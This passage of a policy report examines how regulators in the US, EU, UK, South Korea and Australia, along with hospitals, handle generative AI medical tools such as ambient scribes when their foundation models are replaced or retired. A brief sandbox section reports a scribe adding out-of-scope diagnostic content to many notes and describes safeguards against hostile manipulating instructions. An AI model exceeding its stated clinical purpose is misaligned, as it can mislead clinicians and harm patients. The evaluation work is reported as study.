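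A few generative tools being prepared for FDA review have received breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers and priority but does not allow it to sell the device. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing software to interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI has a tool that analyses pathology images alongside clinical data.

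The FDA is also testing a more radical option in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Companies in the pilot can offer certain digital health devices to patients and collect data on the results without first getting the authorisation they would normally need. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

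TEMPO takes the trade in the discussion paper further by letting patients use these devices before the FDA has authorised them. This could produce evidence while the model is still in use, which is rare in conventional trials. To use that evidence in a later application, a company will need to record which version of the model handled each call. If it changes the model partway through and pools the results, harm from one version could be hidden in the average.

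## How regulators in Europe, the UK and Asia handle changing models

Outside the United States, device regulators also start from the maker's intended use and require a new review when a change is significant. They differ on which changes count as significant, so the same update can need outside review in one country but not in another.

A hypothetical company sells two versions of an ambient scribe. The basic version summarises the consultation for a doctor to check, and the premium version also suggests diagnoses. Both run on the same commercial foundation model, whose developer has just given 60 days' notice that it will retire the model.

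### Two laws for one device in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, and is classed higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

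The maker of an ordinary Class I device declares its compliance itself. An independent organisation approved by a national authority, called a notified body, must certify devices in Class IIa and above. All makers must also evaluate the clinical evidence for their device, though this does not always require a new trial. After certification, the maker must tell the notified body about any substantial planned change, and the notified body decides whether the certificate remains valid.

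The premium scribe is clearly a device in at least Class IIa. The basic one may fall outside the regulation if its only purpose is documentation, but summarising involves more interpretation than transcribing, and two makers could reasonably reach different conclusions.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. A device that relies on AI generally counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so the premium scribe would count.

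The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A maker that described future model replacements and their tests in its original application could therefore argue that a replacement was not a substantial modification. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the maker would still have a separate duty to notify under device law.

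The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the start date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. That is four years after the Act came into force, long enough for five to eight generations of models at the rate Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate.

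According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies the scope of the grace period for products already on the market at that date. The high-risk duties apply to these products only if their design changes significantly. If the premium scribe is on sale before August 2028 and its maker replaces the model in 2029, the replacement could bring the product under these duties for the first time. Makers therefore have a reason to upgrade just before the deadline and delay upgrades after it, but they could not delay for long because recent Claude models have lasted only 12 to 15 months.

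Unlike device law, the AI Act puts duties on the companies that make foundation models. Since August 2025, they have had to give documentation to businesses that build on their models and keep it current. The FDA has so far only suggested that developers might share such information voluntarily. The EU duty should help the scribe's maker assess a replacement model, but it does not set a minimum notice period for retiring the old one.

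Makers may not have to satisfy two tests for long. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The law firm expects legislators to resolve the overlap mainly through the revision of the device rules. Until they do, a maker planning for 2028 has to prepare for requirements that may change again.

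### Where the UK draws the line for note-writing tools

Great Britain still applies regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. On 29 July 2026 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which covers the kind of product in the example. The table condenses the guidance's nine illustrations of which tools are devices.

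| What the tool does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises it for a clinician to check | No |
| Sorts what was said into medication lists and similar fields | No |
| Suggests billing or diagnosis codes for conditions named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises, but the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
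| Offers optional "insights" that include possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Analyses test results and recommends diagnoses for a report | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without asking a clinician | Yes |

Of the two scribes, therefore, only the premium one is a medical device in Great Britain. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a maker whose advertising or product design implies the opposite.

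A scribe that is a device falls into Class I or Class IIa. It belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". A scribe meets this test if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis or is claimed to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, has to certify a Class IIa scribe. The premium scribe would probably be in Class IIa.

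The MHRA tells makers to check whether device law applies "with every change of their product". Replacing the model in the basic scribe would call for such a check, but the maker does it alone. The maker will usually find that the answer has not changed, because the choice of technology does not determine the product's intended purpose.

However, the new model may behave differently, for example by adding possible diagnoses to notes without being asked. The MHRA expects makers to design their products to stay within their stated purpose, but it also says that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new purpose. The basic scribe could therefore do some of what the premium one does and remain outside device law.

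In *Ambient voice technology regulation*, the industry body techUK welcomed the guidance's clarity. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who objected that clinicians would have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argued that scribes do more than take dictation, because they select what is important enough to include. It also warned that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them.

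The MHRA's own examples support that warning. The tool that "guides diagnosis" does the same thing as the plain summariser, and only the advertising differs. The distinction has some logic, since doctors may rely more heavily on a tool whose maker tells them it improves diagnosis, but a summary that leaves out an allergy is just as dangerous however the tool is advertised.

The college also objects that clinicians and hospitals will now bear more of the responsibility for errors. How much protection they have lost is debatable, because many scribes had been in Class I, where nobody outside the company checks the intended purpose before the product goes on sale. Registration did give companies a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents, and that duty is probably the bigger loss when the underlying model keeps changing.

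### How the NHS guidance changed

The MHRA's position reversed advice that hospitals had been following. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had told them in Version 2 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that a tool using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". It also required suppliers on its national register to hold at least a Class I registration. Version 3 came out on the same day as the MHRA's guidance and aligned NHS England's advice with it. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Version 3 puts more emphasis on reassessing a product when its functions change.

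NHS England dates its first guidance to 27 April 2025 and the third version to 29 July 2026. Two revisions in 15 months is much faster than any of the international ethical guidelines have been revised. The drawback is that a hospital that chose a supplier partly for its device registration found a few months later that the product may never have needed one.

Hospitals still have duties when a scribe is not a medical device. According to Version 2, NHS safety standards apply to all digital products. The supplier has to document the safety of its product, and the hospital has to keep a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring them. These duties don't depend on the product's intended purpose, so a model replacement that introduces a new kind of error belongs in the hazard log even if the MHRA does not regulate the scribe.

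On the day of the MHRA's announcement, NHS England and the MHRA wrote jointly to hospital chief executives. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) asks boards to ensure that someone reviews any change in function that could alter a product's legal status. It also asks for contracts that let the hospital monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". For the basic scribe, such a contract is the main protection, because it can require the supplier to announce a replacement model and share its test results, which device law does not. The hospital must negotiate these terms before signing, and a small clinic may have little bargaining power.

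### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA tests its rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator work through a difficult case together before deciding what the rules should be. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. Three of the seven involved generative AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the results.

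The first was TORTUS, a scribe made by Tortus AI. Without active safeguards, about 39% of notes from real consultations contained signs of content beyond documentation, the tool's intended purpose. With safeguards, the share fell to 20%.

One of the safeguards, which removes invented content, worked equally well in simulations and in clinics. Another, which blocks attempts to manipulate the tool with hostile instructions, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in simulations but made no significant difference in clinics, because doctors were not trying to trick the software. A maker that tested a new model only against simulated attacks could therefore overestimate how much this second safeguard helps in clinics.

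TORTUS also scored 0.989 for precision in real use, which suggests roughly one error in 90 items. Some of the programme's expert advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted they could not guarantee that level themselves. The MHRA warns that doctors may check such an accurate tool less carefully over time.

These results need some caution because, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies carried out and analysed all the tests themselves, with advice from the agency on the design. However, a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its product exceeds its purpose, so the 39% is more credible than a flattering figure would be.

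The second product, from the weight-loss company Numan, combined a chatbot with monitoring of patients' health. Experts discussed it in a workshop but did not test it. They were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but their view changed when the product explained a patient's own blood results, remembered earlier conversations and was part of a course of treatment. Each feature seemed low-risk on its own, but together they made a wellness product look like a medical device. A company that assesses each update separately could turn its product into a medical device without noticing, so the MHRA recommends periodic reviews of the whole product.

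The third case, NHS England's own Safe Summarisation tool, is the most useful for model replacement. It drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its team wrote a change control plan that covers new instructions, new reference data and a new foundation model. The plan specifies what can trigger each change, what evidence the team needs and who has to approve it.

Before replacing the model, the team checks the same qualities it monitors in daily use, including how often the tool invents content, whether its statements are grounded in the patient's record and whether the summary is complete. If the new model misses a threshold, the team does not make the change. The amount of scrutiny depends on how different the new model is. A successor from the same family may count as a minor change, and one that reasons differently as a major one. The team also found that it could not rely on another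 AI model alone to grade the summaries, and clinicians had to calibrate the scores.

This is close to the test-based plan that would suit generative devices in the United States, and it is the best worked example of how to replace a foundation model. But this type of product will probably never need an authorised plan, because under guidance that the MHRA published a month after the Airlock report, a tool that only drafts discharge summaries for a clinician to check is not a device.

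### New British rules, and how long they will take

British law did not provide for change control plans while the Airlock cases were under way. Companies had to judge whether a change was significant using guidance that the MHRA itself describes as fragmented and dated. The MHRA found that the type of technical change is not enough to determine whether a change is significant. For instance, if clinicians no longer had to confirm a skin cancer tool's results, the risk to patients would change even though the model stayed the same.

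On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published a draft law that would fill the gap. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that the draft law would introduce these plans for software devices. An approved body would assess the plan along with the device. Class I devices could not use the plans because they have no approved body to agree one.

Hill (2026), in *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices*, does not expect the law to take effect before early 2027. The draft allows a transition of up to three years. It would also let some devices into Great Britain based on approvals from Australia, Canada or the United States, subject to conditions. FDA decisions about model updates could then affect British patients too.

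In September 2025 the MHRA also set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on more thorough reform. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main proposals. New AI models would start with a limited authorisation and gain a fuller one after performing well under supervision. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use, the public could look up its safety information, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

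The Commission found that keeping AI safe requires timely changes to the model, and that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device and suggests that some products now in Class I need more than self-registration. In its earlier research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance.

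None of this is binding yet. The government had not yet responded when the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report on 10 September. McDonald (2026), in *Is regulating AI in the NHS the right decision?*, supports the shift to continuous oversight but notes that many of the 44 recommendations are only for the MHRA or the health department to "consider" something. McDonald, a former NHS psychiatrist, advises a health software company, but the point is fair because everyone can accept a recommendation to consider a rule even if no rule follows.

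### South Korea and Australia

South Korea instead wrote guidance specifically for generative devices. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on their approval and review in January 2025, the same month a new law on digital medical products took effect. It covers which generative products count as devices and how companies should prepare their applications, including evidence of performance and clinical validity. The FDA published its discussion paper on the subject 19 months later.

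A dedicated guideline clearly helps companies, because they do not have to guess how rules for older software apply to a tool that can answer almost anything. But it mainly covers the first approval. The Korean approach will be tested harder when makers of approved devices have to replace their foundation models, because a device can have to go back to the ministry after a change that matters to safety or performance.

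Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, takes almost the same position on scribes as the MHRA. It counts a scribe as a medical device if the tool proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not mention, but not if it only records what was said. The supplier must enter a scribe that counts as a device in the national register before selling it. In 2025 the regulator raised concerns that some scribes on sale were already making such suggestions without approval. We would expect this problem from the TORTUS figures, although a supplier may also have added the feature deliberately.

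### The same replacement in four systems

With 60 days until the old model shuts down, the company's obligations depend on which version of the scribe it sells and where. The table applies if neither version's stated purpose changes and the company has no pre-agreed plan for the replacement.

| | Basic scribe: summarises only | Premium scribe: also suggests diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Possibly not a device; if not, no regulator reviews the change | Notified body reviews it if substantial; the AI Act may require more from August 2028 |
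| Great Britain | Not a device; the maker checks its status and the hospital relies on its contract | Probably Class IIa; approved body reviews it if significant |
| South Korea | Probably not a device | Device; significant changes need the ministry's approval |
| Australia | Not a device | Device; the maker has to keep its evidence and registration valid |

In all four places, the maker of the premium scribe is under the same time pressure before the shutdown date as a US device maker. A pre-agreed plan would help most here, and the draft British law would permit one.

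By contrast, the maker of the basic scribe can switch to a new model on the first day in most of these systems, without showing a regulator any test results. Suppose the new model writes smoother notes but more often leaves out medicines that the patient has stopped taking. A doctor who later relies on one of those notes could prescribe a drug that has already harmed the patient. This error could do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis from the premium version, but only the hospital or the supplier is in a position to find it.

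A hospital can make a useful check with modest effort by reviewing 200 notes from each model. It would very probably notice if out-of-scope content rose from 20% to 39%, the rates for TORTUS with and without its safeguards, but it could easily miss a rise from 20% to 25%.

Companies can also respond to these differences by removing features. The maker might avoid the review by selling only the basic version in Europe, without diagnostic suggestions. Patients there would miss some good suggestions as well as some bad ones. The underlying model would be unchanged, so it would still tend to offer suggestions unprompted.

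### Whether device law can be adapted

Ong, Ning and colleagues (2026) think the problem lies in the framework itself. In *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices*, they discuss the limits of applying current medical device law to language models and call new approaches an urgent priority. They want countries to collaborate on regulatory science, with expertise from many fields and attention to the needs of diverse populations.

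The argument for this view starts with a device's intended purpose, which determines its class, the evidence it needs and how significant later changes are. This approach suits software built to detect one disease in one kind of scan, but when a tool can respond to almost anything, tests of its stated purpose cover only part of what it does in the clinic.

The MHRA accepts much of this diagnosis, but after the second phase of the Airlock it concluded that the existing framework needs "targeted clarification, practical guidance" and, in some areas, new legislation. On this view, regulators can keep the basic structure and add the missing parts, such as change control plans and better monitoring. Starting again would take years, and companies would have to work under the old rules in the meantime. A new framework written around today's chatbots could be out of date by the time it took effect.

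The two camps overlap. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the National Commission, is one of Ong's co-authors, and the Commission's proposals build on the existing device system.

For changes to products that are already regulated as devices, the evidence favours adapting existing rules. The Safe Summarisation team wrote a workable plan for replacing a foundation model using existing concepts from device law, and the AI Act allows for changes that a manufacturer has planned. These regulatory systems mostly lack the legal procedures for handling such changes and the time to use them.

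Ong and colleagues make the stronger argument about which products count as devices. More guidance on intended purpose will not help much when a tool exceeds its purpose in one note out of five and is still legally a documentation aid. Regulators could judge products by what they do instead of what their makers claim, but they would then have to deal with every summariser on the market, including many that cause little trouble.

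A less drastic option would be to leave these products outside device law but require their makers to tell hospitals before replacing a model, share the results of a standard test and report serious errors. The MHRA's recommendations from the Airlock point in this direction. They call for consistent oversight of healthcare products that fall outside device law, but do not say who would be in charge of it.

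## How hospitals, accreditors and developers check models in use

Vendors can change the model in most ambient scribes without a regulator's review, so any check before the new version reaches patients is left to the vendor or the hospital. Even for an authorised device, the regulator's review cannot show how well the device works with a particular hospital's records, templates and staff.

### From selection to withdrawal

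A hospital first has to decide which tasks to give to generative AI. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), an Australian review, recommends that health services adopt tools in order of risk, starting with documentation, then rosters and bed management, then safety monitoring, and finally clinical decisions and advice to patients. It also recommends that every tool come with a model card describing its training data, test results, biases and conditions of use. A vendor that builds on a commercial model often cannot describe the training data, but it can state the exact model version and when it last ran its tests.

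The hospital then tests the tool on its own past cases. Scott and colleagues consider this necessary even for tools with regulatory approval. One reason, according to AI guidance from the Joint Commission (2025), which accredits US hospitals, is that fitting an authorised tool into existing routines can disrupt them and lead to errors. For example, a vendor may have tested its discharge summariser on typed medication lists, while the hospital scans handwritten ones.

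If the results are good enough, a committee approves the tool for a defined task. The approval should cover one combination of model version, instructions and documents. Otherwise nobody can tell a year later whether the tool in use is the one the committee approved.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it should keep for the next update |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Compares products for one task | Model card and exact model version |
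| Local testing | Runs the tool on its own past cases | The cases, the answers and the clinicians' marks |
| Approval | Sets limits and names someone who can switch the tool off | The limits, instructions and documents in force |
| Monitoring | Reviews samples, corrections and complaints | Results for each model version |
| Update | Reruns the stored cases and compares the answers one by one | The new answers and marks |
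| Withdrawal | Goes back to the old way of working | The reason, and a list of affected records |

Hospitals can most easily monitor how often staff correct the tool's drafts, which Scott and colleagues list as a proxy measure, but this rate can mislead. In the earlier example of a scribe whose upgrade made doctors less careful, doctors corrected 4% of notes before the upgrade and 0.8% after it. A dashboard would show the four-fifths drop in corrections but not the slight rise in the share of finished notes containing an error. The hospital therefore needs a second clinician to check a sample of notes independently.

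Scott and colleagues also suggest statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits around normal variation and treats any result outside them as a warning. Suppose a hospital checks 100 notes a month and the tool normally gets 90% right. Chance alone gives the monthly score a standard deviation of √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100), or three percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at 81% and 99%. False warnings of a decline would be rare, about one in 500 months. But if accuracy fell to 85%, the score would drop below 81% in only about one month in nine, so a warning would take about nine months on average, which is most of the lifetime of a recent Claude model. Monitoring on this scale can detect a large drop in accuracy, but to find a smaller one the hospital has to run a planned test when the model changes.

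Withdrawing a tool is hard because staff may have arranged their clinics around the time it saves. The hospital needs a fallback that works the same day, and may have to recheck records that the faulty version helped to write. It also has to consider what patients would get instead. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm wants the FDA to compare AI devices with the care patients would realistically receive without them, which in rural areas may be none. This is a good argument for tolerating an imperfect tool. It is a weak argument for keeping one that misses emergencies, because a patient who is falsely reassured may stay at home when they might have sought help if they had received no advice.

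### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose a discharge summariser gets 90% of cases right, and the hospital wants to know whether a new model has cut that to 85%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a real fall of this size (80% power). The corresponding values on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.842.

The hospital could test each version on a different set of cases. Chance then affects both scores. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.1275 at 85%. The number of cases for each version is

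*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

It is more efficient to give both versions the same cases, because a difference in how hard the two sets are can no longer blur the comparison. Only the cases on which the versions differ then count. Suppose the new model gets 8% of the cases newly wrong and 3% newly right. Accuracy falls by the same five points, and 11% of the results change. The hospital now needs

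*n* = (1.96 × √0.11 + 0.842 × √(0.11 − 0.05²))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 343

The hospital has to guess the 11% in advance. If 10% of cases were newly wrong and 5% newly right, accuracy would still fall by five percentage points, but the test would need about 469 cases. Some answers change by chance even when the model has not changed, so it helps to run the old version twice and count how many answers differ.

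Severe errors are too rare to show up in an average. If a hospital checks 300 summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1% by the 3/*n* rule used for shadow deployment. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 300 summaries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A small hospital that discharges 6,000 patients a year could pass this test and still produce nearly 60 dangerous summaries a year.

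The table shows what this means for a small hospital, assuming marking an answer takes five minutes and one clinician can spare four hours a week.

| Test | Answers to mark | Hours | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each version | 1,366 | 114 | 28 |
| Same cases for both versions | 686 | 57 | 14 |
| Same cases, with the old version's answers already marked | 343 | 29 | 7 |
| Severe errors in the new version only | 300 | 25 | 6 |

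The clinician can look for severe errors while marking the 343 answers, so the last two rows together take less than 13 weeks. But the hospital can finish within the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises only if it has kept the old answers and marks and the vendor passes on the notice within about ten days. It could not also test a second tool in that period. Testing only 100 cases would take about eight hours but would detect the five-point fall at most a third of the time.

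Large hospitals are in a better position. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres do a lot of internal scrutiny of AI tools. By contrast, the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) warns that rural and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for governance and continuing measurement, and says many have not adopted AI tools as a result. The association had a reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for grants and technical help, but the hours in the table make the shortage believable. Doctors' practices have similar trouble. The group that represents their managers told the US health department that governance capacity, training and money all shape what practices can do with AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate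 AI Adoption*.

Hospitals that use the same product could each do less work by sharing the evaluation. Ten hospitals could mark 35 cases each, in about three hours. Scott and colleagues suggest that large health services set up clinical AI units, which could also validate tools for similar or affiliated services. They prefer central evaluation for tools that are widely used or high-risk. Each hospital would still have to check some of its own cases, because a pooled result can hide a problem at one hospital, such as one where many patients speak a different language.

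### The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems and technology companies, published guidance for hospitals. CHAI (2025) said the guidance was meant to keep pace with the field and to be usable by hospitals with any level of resources.

The guidance asks each hospital to put leaders, clinicians and specialists in IT, compliance, safety and privacy in charge of its AI tools throughout their life cycle. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the hospital should also report AI activities and adverse events to its governing board. The law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* summarises the monitoring provisions, under which hospitals should validate tools regularly, assess their outputs and the relevant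 outcomes, make sure the tools rely on current data, and keep a dashboard. When buying a tool, hospitals should also discuss who will monitor it.

Regular validation is the provision that matters most when a model changes, but a fixed schedule is not enough. A hospital that validates its AI scribe every January could use a model installed in February for eleven months before testing it. The hospital's own policy should therefore also require a new test after any update.

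In 2026 CHAI turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 healthcare organisations helped with the playbooks. The playbooks cover eight elements, including the management of life cycles and outside suppliers. The certification standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

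The programme does not validate individual products, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports. This is sensible because models change often, and a certificate for a hospital's procedures can remain valid through many updates. But a certified hospital can still use a poor tool, and patients may mistake the certificate for approval of the software.

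Early demand seems to come from organisations that were already interested. An executive at Baptist Health, a US health system, told Healthcare Innovation that Baptist and many others had long awaited the certification. Because the programme is voluntary, hospitals that already do most of what it requires will probably apply first, and the number of certificates will be a poor measure of practice at other hospitals.

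Opinions differ on whether small hospitals can meet the standards. William Walders, a Joint Commission executive, told Healthcare Dive that organisations can adopt the certification however mature their governance is. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* says the underlying guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals. Both could be right, because a small hospital can write a policy and name a responsible person within a few weeks but would struggle to mark 343 answers after every update.

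As of April 2026, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* describes meeting those requirements as a precondition for billing public and private insurers, so adding the guidance to them would put far more pressure on hospitals than a voluntary certificate does. In the meantime, the guidance could plausibly affect liability, because an injured patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital had not done what its own accreditor recommended.

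### Contract terms that help

A hospital cannot test an update it does not know about, so its contract with the vendor largely determines whether any of these checks happen.

| Term | What it gives the hospital | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to retest before the switch | The vendor may get only 60 days' notice itself |
| Pinned version | The same model until someone decides to change it | The developer retires the version |
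| Overlap period | Access to both versions for a test on the same cases | The vendor has to keep two versions running |
| Audit logs | The version, instructions, documents and output behind each note | Logs contain patient data that the hospital has to protect |
| Performance reports | The vendor's results against agreed limits | The vendor may choose easy tests |
| Right to suspend | A way to stop without a penalty | Staff may have no fallback |

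The contract should define "change" broadly. If it covers only changes to the model, the vendor can rewrite the standing instructions or alter how the system searches medical documents without telling anyone. The contract should also set a deadline, such as five working days, for the vendor to pass on a developer's notice that it is retiring a model.

Audit logs are most valuable after something has gone wrong. Suppose a pharmacist notices that a discharge summary left out a patient's blood thinner. The hospital can use the logs to find every summary that the same model version wrote for patients on blood thinners, and check a few dozen records. Without logs, it has to recheck months of summaries or hope the error was isolated.

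The American Hospital Association wants standards that would require device vendors to measure performance, set thresholds for further evaluation and tell users how well the product is working. A large health system could negotiate all three into its contracts today. A rural hospital probably has to sign the vendor's standard contract, so it would gain more from a rule that applied to every vendor.

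### What incident reports capture

US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The American Hospital Association objects that these categories leave out problems specific to AI. It suggests recording the algorithm's stability and any mismatch between the training data and the patients hospitals use the device on. For a generative tool, the exact model version would be at least as useful, because without it nobody can connect a cluster of reports to an update. Most AI scribes and general chatbots are not medical devices, so their makers do not have to file these reports.

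According to Katten, the Joint Commission and CHAI encourage hospitals to share AI safety events voluntarily and in blinded form, so that others can learn from them without a new regulatory burden. Anonymity should make hospitals more willing to report. But if the blinding also removes the product's name and version, other hospitals will not know whether they use the same product.

Error-reporting systems record only the errors that someone notices and attributes to the AI tool. A doctor who finds an allergy missing from a note may add it without reporting the error, or assume that a colleague forgot it. Some harms also look too minor to report. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that patients experience a malfunctioning device as extra visits, extra tests, confusion or distress, which traditional metrics rarely include. Healthcare Dive also quotes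 Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic condition, who wants companies to be more open about when they update their models. Patients who knew about an update might be quicker to report changes.

Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the tool. Suppose one version of a scribe writes 100,000 notes and prompts ten reports, and its successor has so far written 10,000 notes and prompted four. The number of reports has fallen, but the rate has risen from one to four per 10,000 notes. Four reports are too few to prove that the new version is worse, but they are a good reason to test it.

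### Who should answer for a tool's performance

Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association's latest recommendations are dated 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Ten months earlier, the association had told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for "the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in a system they cannot inspect. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to monitor the tools.

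The time testing takes supports the providers' view. If 500 hospitals each marked 343 answers after an update, their clinicians would spend about 14,000 hours in total, much of it on the same work. The vendor could do the common part once and share the results. Owens also thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but she told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals still have to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

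Device makers say they already have monitoring duties. In the FDA's earlier consultation on monitoring, AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide robust ways to validate a design and monitor it after sale, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It said locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, Healthcare Dive reported. That distinction works poorly for commercial language models. A model pinned to one version would count as locked because it does not learn from a hospital's patients, but its developer may retire it within about a year, and medical guidelines may change sooner.

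The makers' better argument is that they have limited control over how hospitals and doctors use their tools. A vendor cannot stop a hospital from loading an outdated sepsis pathway, or a doctor from using a discharge summariser to choose a treatment. It may never learn what happened to the patients. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) adds that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools in use, and how. It wants public-private partnerships to work this out and opposes burdensome mandates. But if responsibility for monitoring is unclear, a clear legal duty might assign it faster than a partnership would.

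The vendor often does not control the foundation model either, but under the FDA's proposed master files it would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Making "developers" responsible would therefore mostly place responsibility on the company that sells the scribe or the heart failure app, not the company that retires the underlying model.

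Some of the makers' case also rests on review by clinicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before clinical action is taken, and how well qualified that person is. This is reasonable for a single decision, since a pharmacist who checks a dose can prevent an overdose. Review is less reliable when the reviewer lacks the facts. A doctor who never met the patient is unlikely to notice a missing allergy. Reviewers can also reject good advice, as clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did.

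Individual clinicians are even less able to detect that a model has become worse, so their review cannot replace monitoring by an organisation that sees many cases. Suppose a doctor signs 80 AI-drafted notes a week, and the share of drafts with serious errors rises from 1% to 2% after an update. Even a doctor who caught every error would see the average rise only from 0.8 to 1.6 a week, which is hard to tell from an ordinary bad week. Across 50 such doctors, errors would rise from about 40 to 80 a week, and a hospital that logged them would notice almost immediately.

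Legal thinking seems to be moving the same way. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* finds that emerging liability models favour shared enterprise responsibility, in which the organisations involved share the liability. Scott and colleagues want the law to define when a clinician is liable for a justifiable decision to accept or reject AI advice. A fair division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The model's developer would announce changes, the vendor would retest the finished product, and the hospital would check it on local cases and be responsible for its own documents and settings. Clinicians would remain responsible for their decisions about individual patients, but not for finding faults that only show up across thousands of notes.

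The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative tools, or to decision support that clinicians review independently. It argues that such tools may be in use for only about six months, and that extra requirements would delay them. This exemption would undercut the association's own position, because it would cover many of the generative tools that hospitals now use. If vendors have no duty to monitor those tools, hospitals will have to do it, including the rural ones that the association says lack the staff.

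## Licensing, review boards and staged pilots as ways to keep standards current

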